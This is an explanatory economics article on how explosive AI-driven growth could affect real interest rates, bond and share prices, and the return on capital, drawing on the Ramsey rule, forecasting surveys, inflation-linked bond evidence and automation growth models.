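# Interest rates, asset returns and capital income under explosive AI growth

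## What are interest rates, returns on capital and asset prices, and how would explosive growth touch them?

Interest rates, profits and asset prices all reflect what people receive later for giving up money now. They depend on one another and on how fast the economy grows. The US economy has grown steadily at about 2% a year over the past 150 years (Jones 2023, *The A.I. Dilemma*). Some economists, and many people who build artificial intelligence (AI), think AI could raise the growth rate several times over, perhaps to 30% a year. That would change the terms on which people lend, save and invest, and how income is divided between workers and owners of assets.

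### The basic terms

An interest rate is the yearly price of a loan, as a percentage of the sum lent. The rate in the loan contract is the nominal rate. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, and it measures how much the lender's buying power is expected to grow each year. If people expect prices to rise by 3% a year, a loan at 5% has a real rate of about 2%. Economists call a rate "risk-free" when they treat repayment as certain, as they usually do for loans to the US government.

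Governments borrow by selling bonds, which are promises to pay stated sums on stated dates. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to the end. For example, a buyer who pays $820 for a bond that pays $1,000 in ten years earns a yield of 2%. Most bonds promise a fixed number of dollars, so their yields are nominal. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, are US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. If prices go up by 3%, the government owes $1,030 on a TIPS that began at $1,000. The yield on TIPS is therefore a real interest rate, and anyone can look it up every day in market data.

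The natural rate of interest, written r* and pronounced "r-star", is the short-term real interest rate that would hold once temporary disturbances have passed. It can't be observed directly, so central bankers estimate it and compare their own rate with it. If r* is 1% and the actual real rate is 2%, the central bank is holding spending back. Cristina Arellano, an economist at one of the US central bank's regional banks, ties r* more to consumption growth than to output growth. In the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), she points out that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of US consumption, so a boom in that sector may move r* less than the same boom elsewhere would.

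Capital, in economics, means the machines, buildings and software that people use to produce other things. The return on capital is what it earns in a year, minus the value it loses, as a share of its price. A delivery van that costs $50,000, brings in $15,000 a year after fuel and the driver's wage, and loses $10,000 in resale value over that year has a return of 10%. Most people who own business capital own it through shares. Shares are risky, so investors want a higher return from them than from safe bonds. The extra return they expect is called the equity premium. If investors expect 7% from shares and can get 2% from safe government bonds, the premium is five percentage points.

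The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a capital share of 40%. In the most extreme of its three scenarios for 2030, the share rises to 55%.

### What a future payment is worth today

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now can earn interest in the meantime. At a rate of 2%, $100 grows to $102 in a year, so a certain payment of $102 next year is worth $100 today. An asset is a claim on a series of such payments, and its price is their sum after each one has been marked down for the wait. With C₁, C₂ and so on for the payments in each year, and r for the interest rate,

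P = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Economists call this the present value of the payments, and they call the marking-down discounting. When payments are risky, investors add a premium for the risk to r.

A government bond that pays $1,000 in ten years and nothing before then is worth 1,000/1.02¹⁰, or $820, when the market rate is 2%. If the rate rises to 5%, the price drops to 1,000/1.05¹⁰, or $614. The government still owes the same $1,000, but the holder has lost a quarter of the bond's value because a new buyer can get 5% elsewhere and will not pay more than $614. The loss is larger when the payment is further away, so the same rise in rates takes about 3% off the value of a payment due in one year and 58% off one due in thirty.

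If an asset pays D next year and the payment then grows at a rate g forever, its price is P = D/(r − g), where r is the discount rate and is larger than g. A share with a $5 dividend next year, a discount rate of 7% and dividend growth of 2% is worth $100. If only the discount rate rises, to 10%, the price falls to $62.50, but if dividend growth also rises by three points, to 5%, the price stays at $100. An economic boom that raises interest rates is therefore bad for people who already hold claims to fixed payments, while its effect on people who hold claims to growing payments depends on whether the discount rate or the growth rate rises more.

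### The safe loan, the new machine and the old asset

Different assets can earn very different returns in an AI boom, though people speak of "returns" as if there were one number. Suppose a saver can lend to the government at 5%. In the same economy, a new AI chip costs $10,000 and brings in $6,000 in its first year after electricity and other running costs. By the end of the year better chips are on sale and the old one would sell for only $6,000, so the owner has earned $6,000 and lost $4,000 in resale value, a return of 20%. Meanwhile, a farmer whose field lies beside a power line is offered twice what the land was worth last year, a gain of 100%.

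Risk explains part of the gap between the return on the loan and the return on the chip. Demand for computing may disappoint, or next year's chips may be so good that this year's become worthless, and few people would accept those risks for the 5% that the government pays. If chips earn more than enough to compensate for their risk, firms will order more of them, and competition among their owners will bring the return down. But that takes time, and while factories and electricity are scarce, a chip can keep earning far more than a loan. A patent or a long lead over rivals can keep profits high even longer.

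The farmer's gain comes instead from news. Buyers have learned that the field will bring in more rent than they had expected, and they have bid up its price at once. Anyone who buys at the new price gets the rent but doesn't see the price double again. News can also hurt an owner, even when it is good for the economy. The holder of the ten-year bond lost a quarter of its value the day rates rose from 2% to 5%, while a saver who first lent the next morning earned 5% for ten years. Owners of last year's chips likewise lose money when technical progress makes this year's chips worth buying.

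In some models of a fully automated economy, the safe interest rate equals the return on capital. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) sets the safe rate, r*, equal to A − δ once AI can do the work of people, where A is the growth rate of the machine economy before wear and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. The equation omits risk, scarce parts and market power, each of which would make the safe rate differ from the return on machines.

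### How fast is explosive growth?

Transformative AI is AI that affects the economy or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether quickly or slowly. Explosive growth is growth in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, though some writers use the phrase for any growth far above the historical trend.

Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. An economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2/ln(1 + g) years.

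| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Even 10% annual growth would be far outside experience. Jones calculates that forty years of it, compounded continuously, would multiply consumption about 55 times; US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise readers to ask how much richer people will be in fifteen years and work out the growth rate from that. "Twice as rich" sounds bold but requires growth of only 4.7% a year, while "ten times as rich" requires 16.6%.

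### How likely do economists think it is?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) is the most detailed recent survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, and from AI specialists, "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction) and members of the public. The questions were about US rather than world output. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in 2045–49, close to today's rate.

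The survey also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. If it came true, their median growth forecast for 2045–49 rose only to 3.5%, with a range from 1% to 7%, while AI specialists forecast 5.3%. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and found a probability of about 1% overall, and about 5% in the rapid scenario, that growth would exceed 10% in those years. No group's median forecast was close to 30%.

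The economists' reasons were mostly about the economy rather than AI. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that populations are ageing. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, reports that some respondents doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Economists who agreed about the pace of AI still disagreed about growth, and this accounted for much more of the disagreement in the forecasts than differing views on the pace of AI.

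The survey screen showed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled the answers towards the past. The 14% may also be out of date. Moll and Imas, who are sceptical about explosive growth, wrote in September 2026 that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening. If they are right, the forecasts for the rapid scenario matter most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports higher figures for that scenario from a newer panel of economists and other experts, surveyed in June and July 2026. The panel's median expert put growth in advanced economies in 2050 at 5% in that scenario, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

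Moll and Imas call growth above 10% in the next ten to fifteen years "extremely unlikely" and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They grant that nothing in standard growth theory rules out an explosion, but argue that too many things would have to happen together. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, and AI would have to speed up research itself, among other conditions. They have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Much higher numbers are common among AI developers. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% a year, and one of the company's researchers has advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

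### From growth to household incomes

If AI causes explosive growth, interest rates would rise early, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. The Ramsey rule quantifies this effect with a formula that links the real interest rate to impatience, expected consumption growth and the risk of death. Firms would also want money for data centres, power stations and robots.

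So far, AI investment has put only modest upward pressure on r*. The Minneapolis Fed cites projections that the five largest investors in AI data centres will spend close to $1 trillion a year by 2027, up from $200 billion in 2024, while all US private investment is about $5.5 trillion. Yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of US output since 2018, partly because housebuilding has shrunk. Korinek also argues that workers who fear for their jobs save more, which pushes r* down.

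Higher interest rates make it more expensive to finance a new machine. But if the machine can do work that people do now, it may also earn much more, and capital's share of income rises when machines can easily replace workers. Asset prices then reflect both the higher discount rate and the higher profits. Existing bonds with fixed payments fall in price, while shares and land could rise or fall.

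How explosive growth affects a household depends on its wages, its debts and what it owned before the boom. A landlord with a fixed-rate mortgage owes the same dollar amount each month, while the rent he collects may rise. His tenant earns a better rate on a small bank deposit but pays the higher rent, and may have lost a job to automation.

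## Why do standard models say that faster growth would raise real interest rates?

People who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more, because most people prefer a steady standard of living to living frugally now and lavishly later. When nearly everyone expects to be richer, few people want to lend, so the real interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to delay spending and lend instead. The Ramsey rule, which shows how much the rate rises, goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 theory of saving.

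### A saver's choice between this year and next

Suppose a household knows for certain that it will consume C₀ this year and C₁ next year. It can lend a dollar at a real interest rate r and get back 1 + r next year. Whether it should lend depends on how much it values an extra dollar in each year.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth 1/C^γ to someone who consumes C. The exponent, gamma (γ), sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2. People are also impatient, so the household divides the value of anything it will enjoy next year by 1 + ρ, where ρ might be 1%.

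Lending a dollar costs the household 1/C₀^γ now. It brings in 1 + r dollars next year, each worth 1/C₁^γ, and the household marks that down for impatience. If the gain is larger than the cost, the household should lend more, and if it is smaller, less. The balance is right when the two are equal:

1/C₀^γ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × 1/C₁^γ

Solving for the interest rate gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (C₁/C₀)^γ

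Taking logarithms of both sides, with g for the growth rate of consumption, turns this into the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

A single household takes the interest rate as given and adjusts its spending. The world as a whole can't do that, because people cannot eat next year's harvest this year. If everyone expects consumption to grow at the rate g, it is the interest rate that has to move, until people are content with what there is to consume in each year. With ρ at 1%, the rule gives these real rates:

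| Consumption growth per year | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The rule is exact when all rates are continuously compounded. If consumption instead rises by 30% from one year to the next, the yearly interest rate is still 31% when γ is 1, but 71% when γ is 2.

Economists disagree about γ. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use its inverse, the "elasticity of intertemporal substitution", and note that researchers usually set it between 0.2 and 2. That puts γ between 0.5 and 5, and the real rate under 30% growth between 16% and 151%. Even 16% is far above any real rate that rich countries have seen in peacetime.

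A bond's yield depends on growth over its whole life, so long-term rates would rise before a boom began. Suppose people know that growth will jump from 2% to 30% five years from now. With γ at 1, the five-year yield stays at 3%, but the ten-year yield rises immediately to 17% because consumption growth will average 16% a year over the ten years.

### Adding extinction and uncertainty

Now suppose that each year there is a probability δ that everyone dies. A household that lends a dollar for a year gives up that dollar's consumption for certain, but it will be alive to enjoy the repayment only with probability 1 − δ. It therefore needs a higher interest rate to make lending worthwhile, and the rule becomes r = ρ + δ + γg. A yearly extinction risk of 2% adds two percentage points to the real rate, whatever γ is.

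Uncertainty about future income works in the other direction. Suppose γ is 2 and the household expects to consume 100 next year, but the amount could turn out to be 80 or 120 with equal chances. An extra dollar is worth 56% more to it at 80 than at 100, and only 31% less at 120. On average, then, the uncertainty makes a saved dollar about 13% more valuable. The household wants to save more as a precaution, and the interest rate has to fall to discourage it. When consumption growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ, the average value of a future dollar rises by a fraction of roughly ½γ(γ + 1)σ². The full formula is

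r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

In ordinary times the last term is tiny. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 2%, it takes about a tenth of a percentage point off the rate. With a standard deviation of 20% it takes off twelve points, which would bring the 61% in the table down to 49%. (Chow and colleagues subtract ½γ²σ² instead, because they measure g as the average of logarithmic growth. The two versions agree once g has the same meaning in both.)

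The approximation behind the last term fails when people are unsure whether a boom will come at all, so it is better to price the bond directly. Suppose γ is 1 and people see a 90% chance that consumption will grow at 2% a year for the next ten years and a 10% chance that it will grow at 30%. Average growth is 4.8%, so the simple rule would give a ten-year rate of 5.8%. Pricing the bond directly gives 4.0%, one percentage point more than if there were no chance of a boom. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be about twenty times as rich, and an extra dollar would be worth a twentieth as much to them as it is today. Lenders therefore place almost no value on being repaid after a boom, so a 10% chance of one lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which raises the ten-year rate by about one percentage point.

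A 10% chance of extinction over the same decade has almost exactly the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) make the general point in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that it makes no difference to a bond's price whether the world ends or everybody becomes so rich that money stops mattering. Raising γ doesn't change the effect much either. At γ = 2, the 10% chance of a boom still adds only about one percentage point to the interest rate. Rates on ten-year loans would therefore reach 30% or 60% only if people were nearly sure that explosive growth was coming.

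### Why good and bad outcomes push rates the same way

Chow and colleagues first applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 online essay, *AGI and the EMH*, and have since revised the argument as an academic paper. They consider two extreme cases. "Aligned" AI does what people want and, by their definition, raises world growth above 30% a year. "Unaligned" AI causes human extinction. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, because they expect to be rich anyway or not to be alive. In the formula, aligned AI raises g and unaligned AI raises δ, and both changes raise the real interest rate.

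In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compares the effect to a shortage of apples, because the price of savings rises when fewer people offer them. He adds that firms' demand for money to build data centres also pushes rates up, and is probably doing so already. This second force adds to the first, since the simple Ramsey rule does not include investment. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, used both arguments in a 2026 speech quoted in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). He expected AI to lead businesses to invest more and households to save less, and said he had already raised his long-run estimate of r* slightly because of higher productivity.

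Interest rates would rise whether investors expected good or bad outcomes from AI, while share prices would respond differently to each. This makes interest rates attractive to anyone who wants to know what investors expect of AI, but nobody could tell from a high rate whether investors were hopeful or afraid.

### Households that differ from one another

The derivation above treats the whole economy as one household that lives forever. Real people face risks they cannot insure against, such as losing a job, and they grow old and die. Chow and colleagues check whether the result holds in models with these features.

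In an "incomplete markets" model, people can't insure against some important risks, so they save more instead. The interest rate then depends on whoever is keenest to save. Iván Werning of MIT analysed a case in which nobody can borrow and each person's income risk is unrelated to how the whole economy is doing. In that case, r = ρ + γg − φ, where φ is positive and reflects the risks that the keenest saver faces. Subtracting φ lowers the rate, but the rate still rises just as steeply with growth. If φ is two points, ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 1% instead of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 29% instead of 31%.

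The result is weaker if some people's incomes respond more than others' to changes in the economy. Chow and colleagues cite a version of the model by Auclert, Rognlie and Straub in which the slope depends on how strongly the income of the keenest saver, whose saving determines the interest rate, moves with total income. If that person's income moves half as much as everyone else's, they benefit only half as much from good economic news. Higher total consumption still raises the rate in this version, other things equal, but only if the keenest saver's income also grows. Models in which interest rates fall during an AI boom start by dropping that assumption.

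"Overlapping generations" models take ageing into account. In the simplest kind, people work and save when young and live off their savings when old. If γ is 1, the young save a fixed fraction of their wages, so total savings are proportional to their generation's output. Those savings later earn a fixed share of the next generation's output, so they earn more when output grows faster between the two generations. The rule becomes r = ρ + g + k, where k depends on capital's share of income and on population growth. The interest rate again rises one for one with growth, but here the reason has as much to do with what capital produces as with people's wish to smooth consumption. The model also assumes that capital's share of income is fixed, which full automation might well change.

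All these models assume that an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. Chow and colleagues mention two exceptions. If people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that makes everybody equally richer doesn't change the value of an extra dollar. That value may also stay high if AI keeps inventing new things worth buying. In either case, aligned AI would not affect the real rate through saving, but the prospect of extinction would still raise it.

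### Do interest rates rise with growth in practice?

The Ramsey rule is hard to test because nobody can observe expected growth or, for most of history, the real interest rate. Most government bonds have nominal yields, so researchers have to subtract an estimate of the inflation investors expected at the time. Chow and colleagues avoid this estimate by using inflation-linked bonds such as TIPS.

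They begin with four countries: the UK from 1985, Canada from 1991, Australia from 1995 and the US from 1999. For each year, they compare the real yield on the last trading day with the country's later output growth. They use ten-year bonds for every country, and 15- and 20-year bonds where they exist. Countries and years with higher real yields tended to have faster growth afterwards.

The paper acknowledges that this is only a correlation. There is also less data than the charts suggest, because the ten-year periods overlap. The ten years after 2005, for example, share nine years with the ten years after 2006. Up to 2022, the four countries together had only about ten separate decades of data, and their economies tend to rise and fall together. Over the same period, populations also aged, retirements grew longer and people had fewer children, all of which could have lowered interest rates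 regardless of growth.

Chow and colleagues' second test uses professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years, which the survey company Consensus Economics collects for 89 countries. They compare the growth forecasts with real interest rates, which they measure in two ways. Where a country has inflation-linked bonds, they use the yields on those bonds. For the larger group of countries, they take the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtract both forecast inflation and an estimate of the risk that the government will default, based on the price of insurance against default.

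| What they compare | Rise in the real rate per extra point of expected growth: inflation-linked bonds | The same: ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of rates and forecasts | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

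Each pair of numbers covers forecasts of total output and of consumption. The paper favors the estimates based on changes over those based on levels, because a constant error in measuring a country's default risk drops out of the changes. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53. All are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level.

A slope of 0.53 is about half of what the Ramsey rule predicts when γ is 1, and about a quarter of what it predicts when γ is 2. If the slope stayed the same at higher growth rates, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to the real rate. The true slope may be steeper, since errors in measuring what investors expect tend to flatten such estimates. But there is little reason to trust the estimate so far outside the data. Explosive growth would be a change of 28 points, while Chow and colleagues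 left out cases in which forecasters changed their growth estimate by more than half a point between surveys. They did this to avoid periods when the measurements were poor, and report that the direction of the results is the same with those cases included. Changes in expected growth also account for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates in these countries.

Growth forecasts and interest rates could also move together because something else, such as a change in government spending, affects both. A test planned for the paper would use patents to address this problem. When a firm wins a valuable patent, its share price jumps, and economists can use the jump to estimate the invention's value. A wave of valuable patents should raise growth expectations, and it is unlikely to have been caused by that month's interest rates. The introduction to the November 2023 draft describes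 this test as part of the evidence, but the patent section contains no estimates and says only that the work is in progress. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version reports that medium-term real rates are higher in countries and periods with higher expected growth, and also where growth later turned out to be higher.

### The studies that find little or no link

Older research supports the rule much less. Andrews and Farboodi list several studies that found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. James Hamilton and colleagues (2016) found only a loose connection between US growth and the real rate set by the central bank. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019) did not find that safe real rates were higher when productivity grew faster, using US data that mostly run from 1890 to 2016. Claudio Borio and colleagues (2017) looked at 19 countries since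 1870 and found that growth and the other usual explanations fit real rates better over the last few decades than over the whole period.

Chow and colleagues have two answers. The first is that the right test uses long-term rates, because the Ramsey rule describes what happens once prices have had time to adjust. Over a year or two, central banks can hold real interest rates above or below their natural level, because prices and wages adjust slowly. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, the economy slows, so a researcher who looks at short-term rates will find high rates alongside low growth.

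The other answer is that real interest rates are hard to measure. Researchers who study long periods usually estimate expected inflation from past inflation, which can be badly wrong when inflation is changing. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. Using the past figure would have put the real interest rate one percentage point too low. Rates from earlier centuries may also reflect the risk that the borrower wouldn't pay. Estimates of real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, probably because lenders feared default.

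These are good reasons to distrust the older numbers, but not conclusive ones. The point about short-term rates does not apply to the study by Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing (2024), which covers long-term real rates from 1311 to 2022 and is also on Andrews and Farboodi's list. Inflation-linked bonds give cleaner data, but only since the 1980s, which is also the period in which Borio and colleagues found that the standard explanations work best. So the disagreement is partly about whether the last forty years are a better guide than the previous hundred. Measurement was better in the recent period, but many trends also happened to run in the same direction, which could make it a worse guide.

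Recent US experience also shows that real interest rates depend on much besides growth. Rogoff (2024) points out that the yield on ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds fell by about three percentage points and averaged around zero from 2012 to 2021. With γ at 1, expected growth would have had to fall by three points to explain that, from 2% a year to a permanent decline of 1% a year, which nobody expected. Rogoff accepts that slower growth played some part but does not think it was the main cause.

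The evidence indicates that higher expected growth tends to raise long-term real rates a little, at least in recent decades, but it isn't good enough to estimate the effect of 30% growth. The case for very high rates under such growth rests mostly on theory, and on the intuition that people who expected to be twenty times richer in ten years would be reluctant to save at 3%.

### Do people save less when they expect to die?

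The other half of the argument is that people who expect the world to end will stop saving for the future. Nobody has been able to test this directly, so Chow and colleagues collect studies of people who learned something about their own chances of survival.

In Malawi, when AIDS treatment reached some areas before others, people who could now expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In a later experiment there, villagers who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them their actual chances of survival. In the US, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. An American survey also found that people who expected to die sooner saved less, even after the researchers allowed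 for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

Evidence for whole populations is harder to find. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and time spent in education rose by 3% for every extra year of life expectancy. Here many people responded to the same change, though through decisions about schooling rather than about buying bonds.

The people in all these studies faced only their own deaths. Many had children, and parents often save for their children even when they expect to die soon. Extinction would remove that motive too, so it could reduce saving by more than an ordinary risk of death does. On the other hand, a doctor's diagnosis is personal and hard to ignore, and few people take a forecast about AI as seriously.

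The threat of nuclear war is a closer comparison. Joel Slemrod, Bruce Russett and others compared saving during the Cold War with opinion polls about the danger of war and with the Doomsday Clock, a group of scientists' judgment of how close the world is to catastrophe. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where fear of nuclear war was greater. For the US, Chow and colleagues describe the results as showing more saving when people thought war more likely, which would count against their theory. This looks like a slip, because Russett and Slemrod called their 1993 article, based on a survey of 431 Americans, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. The studies seem to support the theory, but only weakly, because saving rates differ between countries and years for many reasons unrelated to war.

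Some critics doubt that people would behave this way. They argue that someone who borrows heavily because he expects the world to end will be ruined if it doesn't, so a sensible person would plan only for the futures in which he survives, since his plans make no difference in the others.

But a card game pays out only at the end, and people enjoy what they consume along the way. A saved dollar is useful only if the saver lives to spend it, so a risk of extinction is a reason to spend more now. The adjustment can be small. Take a household with γ at 2 and ρ at 1% that can lend at 5%. With no risk of extinction, the Ramsey rule tells it to plan for its consumption to grow by 2% a year. With a 1% risk each year, it should plan for 1.5%. It then spends a little more now and expects its consumption to be 16% higher in ten years rather than 22%, so it still has plenty of savings if extinction doesn't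 happen.

Critics may still be right about how people behave. Someone who never thinks about extinction, or who refuses to plan for it, behaves as if δ were zero, and if most investors are like that, the interest rate won't reflect the risk. Even if all investors planned for it, the effect might be small. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 10%. A 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over thirty years, would add only about a third of a percentage point to the thirty-year real rate.

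The survey question also combines extinction with catastrophes that people survive in poverty, and the two could have opposite effects on interest rates. Survivors who were poor would place a high value on their savings. With γ at 2, a 1% yearly risk that everyone's consumption will fall by half therefore lowers the safe real rate by about three points, provided that borrowers still repay their debts afterwards. A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises it by one point.

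## What would capital earn if machines could do all the work?

The Ramsey rule describes the return people require to put off spending. Whether they can get it depends on what machines earn. With ordinary technology, each machine earns less as machines become more plentiful. Trammell's example in *Capital in the 22nd Century* is that a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands. If machines could do all the work, adding more of them would not create a shortage of workers, and the return on capital could stay several times higher than today.

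### From hammers to the AK model

Economists often describe production with the formula Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Under this formula, the owners of capital receive a third of all income. If the number of machines doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26%. Each machine then earns 37% less, because a third of this output is split among twice as many machines. People have added machines for two centuries, and the return hasn't fallen to zero because technology has also made workers more productive, by about 2% a year.

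Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do, including building more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the formula becomes

Y = AK

where A is the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. People may still work, but what they add becomes negligible as machines multiply. The thousandth machine is as useful as the first, so the return no longer falls when people save more.

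Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output, 6% of it wears out each year, and its owners get a third of all income. They earn a third of a year's output on three years' worth of capital, which is 11% a year, or 5% after wear. Now suppose machines take over all the work and output at first stays the same. The owners would get all the income, so their return would rise to 33%, or 27% after wear. Nobody would lend at 5% if they could buy a machine that pays 27%, so without risk the interest rate would also rise to 27%.

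Korinek and Suh (2024) find an even larger increase using different numbers in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can do.) They assume that fully automated capital produces half its value each year and loses 10% to wear. In their model, the return after wear rises from about 6% before automation to 40% after it.

### A high return does not guarantee fast growth

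The Ramsey rule also works in reverse. If people can earn a return of r, they choose a path on which their consumption grows at the rate

g = (r − ρ)/γ

With a return of 27% and impatience (ρ) of 1%, consumption grows by about 26% a year if γ is 1 and by about 13% if γ is 2.

For the economy to grow by 26% a year, the stock of machines has to grow by 26% too, and people also have to replace the 6% that wears out. That takes 97% of output, leaving 3% for consumption. Growth of 13% takes 57% of output. If people kept investing about 20% of output, new machines would barely outnumber worn-out ones and the economy would grow by only 0.7% a year, even though every machine still earned 27%.

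Trammell and Korinek note that a higher interest rate could make people save either more or less. Saving also depends on who receives the income. People who live on capital income now save a larger share of their income than people who live on wages, so total saving could rise as income moves from workers to owners. But it could fall if impatient retirees own most of the capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, where γ is 2, people end up saving 56% of output and the economy grows by 18% a year.

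Even with γ at 1, the simple example falls a little short of explosive growth. For growth to reach 30%, machines would have to produce 37% of their own value each year instead of 33%. That is a fairly small improvement, and a society of robot factories might do far better. If a set of machines could build a copy of itself in one year, A would be 100%.

### If people still do some of the work

The AK model assumes that machines can do everything. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled what happens when they can't, in work that Trammell and Korinek summarise. In their model, production requires many tasks, all of them essential. Each time machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, workers move to the other half, so twice as much labour goes into each remaining task. Automation therefore has the same effect as making workers more productive. If machines take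 over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can grow steadily, as it has for the past century, without exploding.

Korinek and Suh build on this model and simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by about 2%. With ρ set at 4% and γ at 2, the Ramsey rule then gives a long-run return of 8% after depreciation. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task within twenty years or within five, and the return settles at 40%. They took these timelines from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might be five to twenty years away.

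The fourth scenario is a "bout of automation", in which machines quickly learn most tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. The return can reach its full 40% even though people still do some essential work. While there are too few machines to do all the tasks they have learned, people still do some of that work, so another machine is as useful as another worker. As machines multiply, people move to the tasks that only they can do, which happens around the ninth year of the simulation. From then on, labour is scarce again and each extra machine earns less than the last.

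The return falls slowly, though. Korinek and Suh's formula and parameter values give these figures for an economy in which machines can do 95% of tasks and never learn the rest:

| Capital compared with the start | Yearly earnings, as a share of its price | After 10% wear |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 50% | 40% |
| 10 times | 44% | 34% |
| 30 times | 29% | 19% |
| 68 times | 16% | 6% |

Capital has to grow 68-fold before its return falls back to the 6% it earned before the automation. That would take 23 years even if capital grew by 18% a year throughout, and savers would add capital more slowly as the return fell. The 68-fold figure depends on how badly the economy needs the last 5% of tasks. The table uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.3, machines are a poorer replacement for the missing human work, and the return is back at 6% when capital has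 grown only about 17-fold.

### Weak links

The figure of 0.3 comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, who call essential tasks "weak links" because output depends most on the tasks that an economy does worst. They find that if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of US output, the economy would grow by less than 20% in total and then stop, because it would still need the other two-thirds. For software, which is about 2% of output, the gain would be less than 1%.

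Their historical evidence supports the idea that growth requires machines to keep taking over new tasks. They estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then. This estimate relies on ChatGPT's assessment of which tasks firms automated and when. If the true pace was only half what ChatGPT reported, machines have improved only slightly faster than people, and the argument is much weaker.

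Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second scenario, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

The return on capital can rise a lot in this world even while people remain essential. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that capital owners start with about 37% of income. If growth stays at 2%, capital settles at nearly three times annual output and earns about 8% after depreciation. If growth stays at 10%, capital is scarcer relative to output, settling at only 1.3 times annual output, and earns about 23%. The owners' share of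 income is the same in both cases.

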